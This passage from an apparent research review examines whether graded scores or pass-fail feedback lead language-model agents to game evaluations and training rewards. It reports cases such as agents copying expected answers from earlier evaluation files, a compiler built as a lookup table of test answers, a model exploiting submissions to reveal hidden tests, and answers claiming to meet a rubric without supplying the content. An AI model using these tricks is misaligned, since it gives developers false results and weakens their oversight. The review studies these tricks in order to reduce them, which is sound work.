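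Some evidence also suggests that the step wasn't the main cause. Agents that paid anything paid about $17 on average under mild pressure and $18 under strong pressure. An agent paying only to gain the extra points would have stopped at $10 or $15, so the $20 approval limit may have mattered more. Each agent also handled only one of the customer's five requests, so it saw the resulting score only after deciding how much to pay and had no second attempt in which to use that feedback.

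It isn't clear how much of this was gaming. In about two thirds of the runs that went over the limit, the agent whose payment crossed it could see what the customer had already received. But agents had searched the policy in only an eighth of these runs, and only one agent explicitly acknowledged the limit, so many may not have known about it.

The agents also faced another threshold, a deadline, which gave them a reason not to check the records. They had to resolve each request within six to ten simulated minutes, and a single check took six. Under strong pressure they checked the customer's payment history less often. They met the deadline only 7.3% of the time under either level of pressure.

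### Less cheating under the same threshold

In several of these experiments, researchers sharply reduced cheating without changing the threshold. GPT-5 cheated less when it had a way to stop, even though it still had to pass every test. GPT-6 Astra cheated less when it learned of the auditor, even though it still faced replacement if it missed $20,000 in revenue. Ma and colleagues changed the controls in their simulated service department but kept the task and the rules for evaluating it, and agents then stayed within the $40 limit in all 20 new runs with one model.

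A threshold alone is therefore not enough to make agents cheat at the rates in these studies. Those rates also depend on what happens to an agent that fails honestly and how easily it can succeed by cheating. This is especially clear when the task is impossible, because the agent can't pass honestly however hard it tries.

A graded score might reduce cheating by penalizing honest failure less. But if agents were also threatened with replacement for scoring below the maximum, the pressure to cheat would be about the same. To separate the effect of the threshold from that of the pressure, researchers would have to give some agents a pass mark and others a score, with the same tasks and equally serious consequences for poor results. None of these studies did that. Agents that revise their work to raise a score with no pass mark also sometimes game it.

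## Do language models game graded scores when refining their work?

The earliest clear evidence comes from an experiment with college application essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same language model as judge and author. The judge scored an essay and commented on it, then the author read the scores and comments and rewrote the essay. Researchers call this kind of loop self-refinement when the model's weights stay fixed.

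The researchers began with 23 essays by real students. The judge marked each draft from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and overall. The loop ran for five rounds of editing regardless of the marks. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the drafts against the same criteria. Three of them marked each draft, and nobody saw more than one draft from the same series.

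When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, it gave the originals marks similar to those from human raters. Its marks then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human marks stalled and fell in the last round. GPT-4 also scored its own drafts too high, but the human marks for those drafts were rising by the end. Both models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from the size of these gaps.

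No draft passed or failed and no score ended the loop, so graded feedback is enough to produce gaming, at least in the sense that doesn't depend on motive. But no author model received only a pass or fail, so we can't tell whether that would have led to more gaming or less. The author model also read comments along with its scores, so we can't attribute the gaming to the scores alone.

### A judge that remembers the last draft

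Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each draft without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Only the copy that had seen the previous drafts and its own comments on them gave the rewritten essays inflated scores, perhaps because it gave the author credit for following its advice.

The amount of shared history also mattered. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations and 92 series of drafts per model. With GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and human raters was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles misread the criteria in the same way and that a shared history strengthens the misreading.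 With only 23 essays, though, a real gap could fail to reach significance.

GPT-3.5's marks for grammar and punctuation kept rising along with the human marks, but for depth, detail and style, the human marks stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few. A misplaced comma is easier to agree on than a lack of depth, so a model probably has fewer ways to raise its grammar mark without improving the grammar.

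Generous marks do no harm by themselves. In the simplest case, given by Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, R̂ = R + c, where R is the true quality of an output, R̂ is the judge's score, and c is the same for every output. The judge then ranks all outputs correctly, so the highest-scoring draft is also the best one. The clearest sign of trouble is a revision that raises R̂ but lowers R. GPT-3.5 came close to this in the last round, when its marks stayed high while the human marks fell. GPT-4's generosity was closer to a harmless constant.

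A score can also leave out something that matters. Pan and colleagues describe another group's experiment from the same year, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic. Engagement has no natural pass mark, so a model trying to raise it has no obvious point at which to stop.

### Pleasing the judge in 2026

A repeat of the essay experiment with current models and human raters is hard to find. Later work has mostly studied loops that improve code or prompts, where researchers can check the result against hidden tests or known answers.

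Wahi reports a case from a company's working system in which an automatic process kept rewriting a prompt to raise the share of answers that a model judge accepted. One change raised the judge's pass rate for the reasoning in the answers from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the answers use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the answers did not identify defects more precisely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a change of this kind as "syntactically legal, semantically vacuous, and metrically triumphant" and compares it to the drift in self-refinement.

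Each verdict in that system was a pass or a fail, but the process optimized the share of passes, which is a graded score. Many loops that test an agent on a set of cases work the same way. Adding up pass-fail verdicts can therefore produce graded feedback.

Wahi also points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect every later answer, while a misleading revision in one conversation may spoil just one. But people can read the prompt and undo the change, though they may not foresee what a small edit will do.

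Some of the gaming in these loops was much cruder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found agents that listed the files in their working directory, opened saved results from earlier evaluations, and copied out the expected answer. Runs that did this scored 100% on all six sets of tests, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Changing the form of feedback would hardly have helped, because a copied answer gets a high score as easily as it gets a pass.

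Training a model on its own verdicts can cause similar inflation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the judge's approval rose in three of five runs while the share of correct answers barely changed.

### Faster programs that speed nothing up

The closest successor to the essay experiment is a study in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) that used measured speed instead of a judge. Agents rewrote 43 GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. After each edit, the agent learned how much faster the kernel ran by itself. The researchers separately measured whether the new kernel sped up the training of a whole AI model. In a second set of ten problems, such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the researchers scored it on all of them.

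Each run lasted 100 steps. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't.

| Model | GPU kernels | Scheduling, packing and similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

On the kernels, the gap between the share of tasks that visibly improved and the share that really improved grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues think agents make most of their real gains early and that later steps increasingly select for exploits. This fits the argument for satisficing, in which the last gains in a score are the least trustworthy.

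Both figures probably overstate the gaming. If a kernel takes 1% of the training time, an honest rewrite that doubles its speed saves only half a percent of that time, which random variation between measurements could easily hide. The growth over time also comes partly from how gaming is measured, because a task can't count as hacked until its visible score improves. The gap would therefore widen as agents found more improvements of any kind, even if the proportion of false ones stayed the same.

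The researchers also had the agent review its work for signs of reward hacking. When it had a 15% chance of doing this after each step, the rate of reward hacking on the kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. The rate didn't fall at all with a 10% or 20% chance, so the drop at 15% looks like chance. A review after each new best score lowered the rate on the kernels to 59.1% but raised it on the other problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

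### A compiler that looks up its answers

The main experiment in *SpecBench* gave agents 30 larger projects, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could run visible tests, each of which covered one feature, and they had many attempts to raise their pass rate. Hidden tests combined the same features. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

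In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can execute. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another attempt was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the search kept the highest-scoring candidate, which was the table.

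Here the graded score gave the real compiler generous credit for partial success, but the table still won because it scored higher. If the feedback had been a single pass or fail on the whole set of tests, both programs would have failed, so the search would not have favored the table over the real compiler, or the real compiler over an empty file.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed when combined with others. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but don't think it was deliberate. An agent that did its best but stopped too early could equally have produced the same result.

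A case study in *SpecBench* helps show how much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores comes from something other than gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a compiler under human supervision without using the benchmark's visible tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points, so the hidden tests were harder even for a program that nobody had fitted to the visible ones. The gap might have been wider if about half of the hidden tests had not come from a collection that the compiler already passed. For agents working alone on the same task, the median gap was 55 points in one of the search setups. Gaming could explain much of that gap, but considerably less than all 55 points.

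Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler. Richer feedback seems to have helped where the agent could do the work but hadn't known it was missing something.

More capable models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, as GPT-4 did in the essay experiment. But Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that the coding company Cursor reported more cheating in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also cheated more on the impossible coding tasks, except for Claude models. The results may differ because *SpecBench* counts programs that fail through lack of skill, and weaker models write more of those.

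### METR's two sets of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published the closest thing to a comparison between graded and pass-fail tasks. In its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, it found far more cheating on RE-Bench, where agents try to raise a continuous score on machine-learning research tasks, than on HCAST, a set of software tasks that are mostly pass-fail.

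Besides receiving graded scores, agents on RE-Bench could see the scoring code, which could account for much of METR's result. An agent that can read how a program measures speed may notice that it could change the clock, which it would otherwise have to guess. On the impossible coding tasks, hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating even though the scoring stayed pass-fail. METR's result is therefore weaker evidence against Jensen's view that graded scoring invites less gaming than a pass-fail threshold than it would be if only the scoring differed.

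The tasks also differ in other ways. A program can nearly always run a little faster, so an agent scored on speed can still gain from a shortcut after doing honest work, whereas an HCAST agent that has solved its task honestly has nothing more to gain. The honest work on RE-Bench may also be harder. METR's comparison shows that agents can cheat often under graded scoring, but it can't show that graded scoring causes the cheating.

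Some RE-Bench tasks aren't purely graded either. METR had reported very high cheating rates on one of them, so a writer for BlueDot set out to reproduce it. The agent had to speed up a script that adjusts a language model's weights, and the final weights had to match those from the original script within a certain tolerance. The task therefore combines a graded score for running time with a threshold for accuracy. An agent that found the correct weights saved on disk could copy them to get a short running time and meet the threshold.

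METR also tested whether the wording of the prompt made a difference. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these additions came close to stopping the cheating, but strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming-competition problems. Those instructions specified what the agent should do when it found a flawed test, whereas "do not cheat" leaves the agent to decide what counts as cheating.

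Hiding the scoring code works only while the agent can't recover it. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to Rogero, the model cheated more often on METR's main suite of software tasks than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. A loop that allows many submissions gives an agent like this more chances to probe the scorer, whether the scorer returns a number or a pass-fail verdict.

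Researchers could separate these explanations by giving all agents the same speed task, but telling some the running time and others only whether it beats a target. They would also need to show the scoring code to half the agents in each group.

### How much honest help is in a message?

Some forms of feedback also help an agent do the work properly more than others. On the specialist-knowledge benchmark described earlier, agents repaired no more faults after a bare failure notice than through fresh attempts, but about twice as many after comments from a model that knew the grading criteria.

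In coding, the value of a bare notice of failure depended on the model. Yen and colleagues compared five attempts in a row, with a notice after each failure, with five independent attempts. The notices raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points on two sets of problems, but changed the rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues think Sonnet could work out why its code had failed without being told. In the coding runs they checked for repeated answers, Sonnet never resubmitted the same program, while Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its revisions.

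The experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute also includes a comparison group of agents that receive no verdict. The table shows how many percentage points performance rose between an agent's first submission and its best one.

| Benchmark | Feedback | Gain without it | Gain with it | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | Correct or incorrect | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
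| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Correct or incorrect | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Correct or incorrect | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Correct or incorrect | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Score | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |

Agents improved on every benchmark even without feedback on their performance. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that feedback helped most where it could guide further search. The only graded score in the table, on HealthBench, didn't clearly help, but HealthBench differs from the other benchmarks in too many ways for this to count against graded scores.

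More detailed comments have limits too. Yen and colleagues used a model to classify 842 revisions and found that only 44% addressed all the feedback. Many of that 44% still failed because the agent broke something that had worked before. A graded score could reveal such a mistake by falling from nine to eight, whereas a pass-fail result would stay at "failed."

### When the honest route gets easier

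Feedback that makes honest progress easier might reduce gaming, whatever its form, because an agent that can see how to fix its work has less to gain from a shortcut. This is an inference, since none of the experiments both varied how much the feedback helped and measured gaming. It fits the results of Thaman's benchmark, where models cheated more when honest work became harder and the shortcuts stayed the same.

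*BAITBENCH* (2026) offers some further support. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Kimi K2.5 took the shortcuts least often (20.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 most often (76.1%). The rates fell as the datasets grew, which the study attributes to legitimate patterns being easier to learn from more data. But the rate was only 16.3% on a task with no legitimate pattern to find, which seems to point the other way. At least part of this is due to that task's judging rules, which didn't count an agent as cheating if it read the test answers but didn't use them in its submission.

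Suppose an agent's leap-year function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. If the feedback is only "failed", the agent may search for the bug for a long time and then start looking for a way around the tests. If the feedback is "1900 is not a leap year, because century years must be divisible by 400", the agent can fix the function in one step, and adding a special case for 1900 would save it almost no work. The detailed message would have the same advantage in a pass-fail loop as it would alongside a score of nine out of ten.

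The inference fails when an honest attempt cannot succeed. For example, if the test for 1900 is wrong, no advice can help a correct function pass. The inference also fails when the advice is wrong. GPT-3.5 received written comments on its essays in every round, but they came from a judge that missed the same flaws as the author, and following them raised the marks more than it improved the essays.

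If the inference is right, the same pass-fail loop could encourage gaming more in some models than in others. A bare "failed" was useful to Sonnet 4.6 but almost worthless to DeepSeek V3.2, so DeepSeek V3.2 would have more reason to look for a shortcut, if it could find one.

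## Does partial credit reduce gaming in training?

Most of the gaming described so far happened while the model's weights were fixed, but a training reward can also make gaming more common on later tasks. Developers of coding models usually choose between a binary reward, given only when a program passes every test, and partial credit, which rises with the share of tests passed. These options resemble the bonus and straight-line pay that Jensen compared. But many training algorithms rescale rewards, which can cancel much of the benefit Jensen expected from straight-line pay.

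### How a reward changes the model

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the formula as

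A = (r − μ) / σ,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here r is the answer's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

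Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem. Seven are honest attempts that each fail at least one test, and the eighth is a hack that passes every test by special-casing them. With a binary reward, the hack earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The hack's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65. Each honest attempt gets about −0.38, whether it was one typo away from working or completely wrong.

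If the honest attempts instead earn partial credit of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, the mean rises to 0.5625 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.250. The hack's advantage drops to about 1.75, so the push towards the hack is a third weaker. The best honest attempt also gets a positive advantage, of 0.95, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like that one too.

This reduction depends on the honest attempts earning different rewards. Suppose all seven are correct leap-year functions that fail only the incorrect test for 1900. They all earn 0.9, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.033, and the hack's advantage is 2.65 again. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lead of one test the same advantage as a lead of ten.

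Li and colleagues also used RLOO, which subtracts the mean of the other rewards in the group from each reward and doesn't divide the result. With RLOO, partial credit works much more as Jensen would have expected.

| Rewards of the seven honest programs | Hack's advantage with GRPO | Hack's advantage with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 (binary reward) | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.2, 0.3, … 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
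| All 0.9 | 2.65 | 0.10 |

With either algorithm, though, the hack's advantage stays positive as long as any program in the group scores less than 1. Partial credit can slow the learning of a hack that earns full marks, but it doesn't reverse it.

Partial credit might have a larger effect on problems that the model can't yet solve. With a binary reward, a group in which every program fails produces no update. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that all the rewards were identical in 60% to 70% of groups during training with a binary reward. If every honest attempt at a problem fails, a hack may be the first answer that the model learns from. With partial credit, the model would usually have already been learning from its better attempts.

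### A prize for code that runs

Partial credit also creates smaller rewards, which a model can game without passing every test. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Agnostics* while training small models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran. Their normal reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They also tried giving 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer.

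During training, the average reward from the smaller 0.2 reward rose clearly faster than the average reward from full solutions. The outputs that the researchers inspected often contained a program described as a "draft" that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0".

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem has a 10% chance of passing, a 40% chance of running but giving a wrong answer, and a 50% chance of crashing. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18. A program that prints "0" is almost certain to run, so its expected reward is about 0.2. GRPO then magnifies the difference. If seven honest programs crash and one program prints "0", the mean reward is 0.025 and the advantage of printing "0" is 2.65, exactly what a full hack gets under a binary reward. Reducing the partial credit wouldn't lower the advantage in that group, because the standard deviation would shrink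 in proportion.

The table gives the share of problems that the models solved in Lua after training. It counts only full solutions.

| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The LiveCodeBench scores are weak evidence, because two other runs with the binary reward and the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The gap on the Codeforces problems is much larger. But the untrained model solved only 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so the models with partial credit had also learned a good deal about solving problems without gaming. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report the scores and describe what they saw, but they don't give a rate of gaming.

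Their 0.2 was also an unusual kind of partial credit. It was a second threshold, set so low that a program could clear it without attempting the problem, and it didn't rise with the number of tests passed. The experiment is a good argument against rewarding signs of effort, but a weaker one against rewarding programs for each test they pass.

Other developers use similar partial rewards because a weak model may never earn a binary one. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gave staged credit for valid syntax, for running and for producing output, with full credit only for passing the tests. The resulting model wrote valid syntax for 60% of prompts and was the only one compared that passed any test. But it did so on only one of 20 prompts, which is too few to show that partial credit helped.

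*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gave a program that failed completely a base reward of −10 and added 0.1 for each expected progress message it printed, such as a message that it had loaded the data. A program could print that message without loading anything, but five such messages would raise its reward only to −9.5. A program that ran and produced a valid submission generally earned between −1 and 1. This large gap protects against gaming whenever at least one program in the group works. If none does, an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards will still favour the program with the most messages.

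### DeepCoder's refusal

Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder, a model for competitive programming, in 2025. They trained it with a binary reward, apparently to prevent gaming. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, the team avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the team wanted to prevent behaviour such as printing memorised answers to public tests, or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem.

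Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw the first of these happen. When they rewarded programs that passed only the public tests, their models learned to write the answers to those tests directly into the code. A binary reward gives no credit for this trick as long as some tests are hidden, but it doesn't protect against hacks that pass every test, such as editing the tests or replacing the grader.

A binary reward is especially risky when a test is wrong, as in the leap-year example, because the model can earn the reward only by hacking. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only problems whose official solution passed every test. That check would have removed the leap-year problem before training began.

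### Is a program that passes more tests closer to being right?

The case for partial credit assumes that a program that passes eight tests is closer to correct than one that passes three. Li and colleagues tested this by training three models with each reward, using the same coding problems, number of steps and settings. They measured accuracy on new problems, not gaming.

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, first with a single attempt and then with at least one success in 16 attempts.

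| Model and algorithm | One attempt: binary | One attempt: partial credit | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the first model and GRPO, partial credit was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared. By the end, the two versions of that model could either both solve or both not solve 97% of the training problems. Switching from partial credit to a binary reward after the first third of training also made little difference.

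The reason was that intermediate scores often steered training in the wrong direction, not that they were rare. In the groups that produced any update, almost half of the programs scored between 0 and 1. One problem asked for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied everything together, divided by each entry in turn, and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time on the larger ones. Another program had a better approach but scored lower because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore made the model more likely to write the brute-force program, which was a dead end, and less likely to write the one that could be fixed.

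To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no program in the group had passed every test. A language model compared each failed program with a correct solution and labeled it "helpful" if it needed only small repairs, or "harmful" if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or was fitted to the tests. On 116 (36.5%) of the 318 problems with both kinds, a harmful program passed more tests than any helpful one. On 225 (57.4%) of the 392 problems, the update reinforced at least one harmful program while discouraging at least one helpful one.

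These percentages don't measure gaming, because a program that is slow or uses a different algorithm from the reference solution can still be an honest attempt. But they do weaken one argument for partial credit, which is that models taught to solve more problems honestly would have less to gain from hacks. In this comparison, partial credit sped up learning at first but didn't raise final performance.

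### Giving harder tests more weight

*Beyond Binary* offers a different explanation for the disappointing results. Most of the tests for a typical problem are easy. For 53% of the problems in one large collection, more than nine tenths of the tests were ones that over 80% of the model's programs passed before training. The share of tests passed depends mostly on these easy tests, so making progress on a hard one raises a program's score very little.

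The method that the paper proposes, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of roughly

w = e^(−αρ) / N(ρ),

where ρ is the share of the model's programs that pass the test, N(ρ) is an estimate of how many tests are about equally difficult, and α is a positive constant. Hard tests count for more, and a crowd of easy tests no longer dominates the total. VeRPO then combines this partial credit with a binary reward for passing everything.

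On a set of Codeforces problems, a model trained with a plain binary reward solved 31.6%. Rewarding only the unweighted share of tests passed gave 29.4%, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that simple partial credit doesn't help. Training with VeRPO gave 40.4%. Not all of that gain came from partial credit, because VeRPO's binary part also favours solutions that need fewer attempts, and training with that part alone gave 34.7%.

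VeRPO's weights could either reduce gaming or encourage it. A program that prints a fixed answer will mostly pass easy tests, so it would earn less than it does from an unweighted share. But a test can have a low pass rate because it is wrong rather than hard. In the group of seven correct leap-year functions and one hack, all eight programs pass the nine good tests, and only the hack passes the wrong test, the one for 1900. As long as VeRPO treats these as two separate levels of difficulty, it would give the wrong test a weight of e^(−α/8), which is more than the e^(−α) it would give the nine good tests combined.

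Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, defend a different formula, which they used to train small models to revise their own programs. The tests run in a fixed order, and the reward is

R = (k / n)²,

where n is the number of tests and k is the number that the program passes before its first failure. A program that passes only the first three of ten tests earns 0.09, compared with 0.3 on a straight line. The tenth test is worth 0.19 instead of 0.1. The formula is a compromise between a slope and a step, with small prizes for early progress and a large one for finishing.

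The starting model solved 62.7% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench. Training with a binary reward raised that to 64.2%, a linear reward to 68.2%, and the squared reward to 70.4%. The order was the same on a later version. Fu and colleagues suggest that the squared reward discourages "hacking early test cases", but they didn't count hacks. The higher scores show that the model hadn't learned to rely on hacks instead of real solutions, since special cases for the training tests would fail on new problems. But a model could still have learned to hack only the problems it couldn't solve.

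Fu and colleagues found a clear advantage for the linear reward over the binary one, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' results. They trained on different problems and included prompts to repair a failed program, where partial credit may be more useful. They may also have stopped training while partial credit still had its early lead. Neither explanation has been tested, and the two studies calculated partial credit differently.

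The squared formula also penalizes some near misses heavily. A correct leap-year function scores 0.81 if the wrong test for 1900 comes last, but zero if that test comes first. Chen and colleagues had similarly given their training reward large steps. Both designs keep some partial credit but reward full success much more, which also increases the reward for a hack that gets full marks.

### Claiming to meet the rubric

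Tests can't grade an essay or a scientific explanation, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible. This reward is graded, but each criterion is still pass-fail, and a model can game it by persuading the judge that its answer meets criteria it doesn't.

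Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models on science questions in this way. In their baseline, a model first learned to imitate answers from a larger "teacher" model that had seen the rubric, then trained on rubric scores. After 600 steps of the second stage, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases typical of claims that an answer is correct or meets the criteria.

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline's answer included claims that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long, and "meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, while another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

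The researchers then had the same judge regrade the suspicious answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of its original score had come from answers that mentioned the required content without providing it.

This didn't happen in every model trained on rubric scores. The researchers' preferred method replaces the first stage with one in which the model writes its own answers and the teacher, which can see the rubric, indicates at each point which words it considers likely to come next. After the same training on rubric scores, only 1.7% of this model's answers contained the suspicious phrases, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

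Both models had the same graded reward, so the form of the reward can't explain the difference. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the baseline picked up claims of compliance from the teacher's answers, and that training then reinforced these claims because the judge accepted them. The developers had told the teacher to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the baseline instead learned to write outlines of answers, which also earned credit without the content.

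The study did not train any model with a single pass-or-fail grade for the whole rubric. But a pass mark would not have kept the physics answer from being rewarded, since it had already earned the maximum score. Telling the judge to look for evidence removed most of the reward for empty claims without changing the grading scale.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading also encourages the milder behaviour of stating guesses as facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

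Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected scores are

answer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
"I don't know": 0.

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader gives only 0 or 1 and always gives 0 for abstaining.

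They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the developer wants it to have before it answers. The expected score of answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected scores for four levels of confidence. (For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.)

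| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This is a derivation of what a score-maximising model should do, not an experiment that trained models under both rules. Kalai and colleagues also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks would favour models that guess.

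Whether a guess counts as gaming depends on what the grader wanted to measure. If the instructions ask for a best guess, guessing is part of what the grader wanted to measure. If they ask the model to answer only when it knows, a lucky guess fits the definition of gaming, even if the model didn't intend to deceive, because it raises the score without the knowledge the score is supposed to represent. Most benchmarks fall between the two, because their designers report accuracy without saying whether they want guesses. Guessing is still much milder than editing a test, because the model is attempting the question and a better-informed guess is more likely to score.

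A finer scale doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses marks from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Scoring an honest admission of not knowing above a wrong answer helps, and a three-value scale can do that.

A coding agent that reports a faulty test instead of special-casing it is in a similar position to the model that admits ignorance. It gets nothing for the report under a binary reward, and even with partial credit, special-casing the test earns more than writing an honest function. A developer could close that gap by giving full credit for correctly identifying a faulty test.

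However, rewarding abstention also gives a model a small incentive to decline questions. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question and one "I don't know". GRPO gives the "I don't know" an advantage of 2.65. That teaches the right behavior if the question is beyond the model. But if the model could have learned to answer it with more practice, it may learn to decline first and then make fewer of the attempts it needed to learn from.

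## Does feedback on the process reduce gaming?

A judge who reads the code can penalize a special case for 1900 even though it passes the test. Psychologists have long compared judging people by their methods with judging them by their results, but mostly to find out which leads to better decisions rather than less cheating.

### Answering for the method

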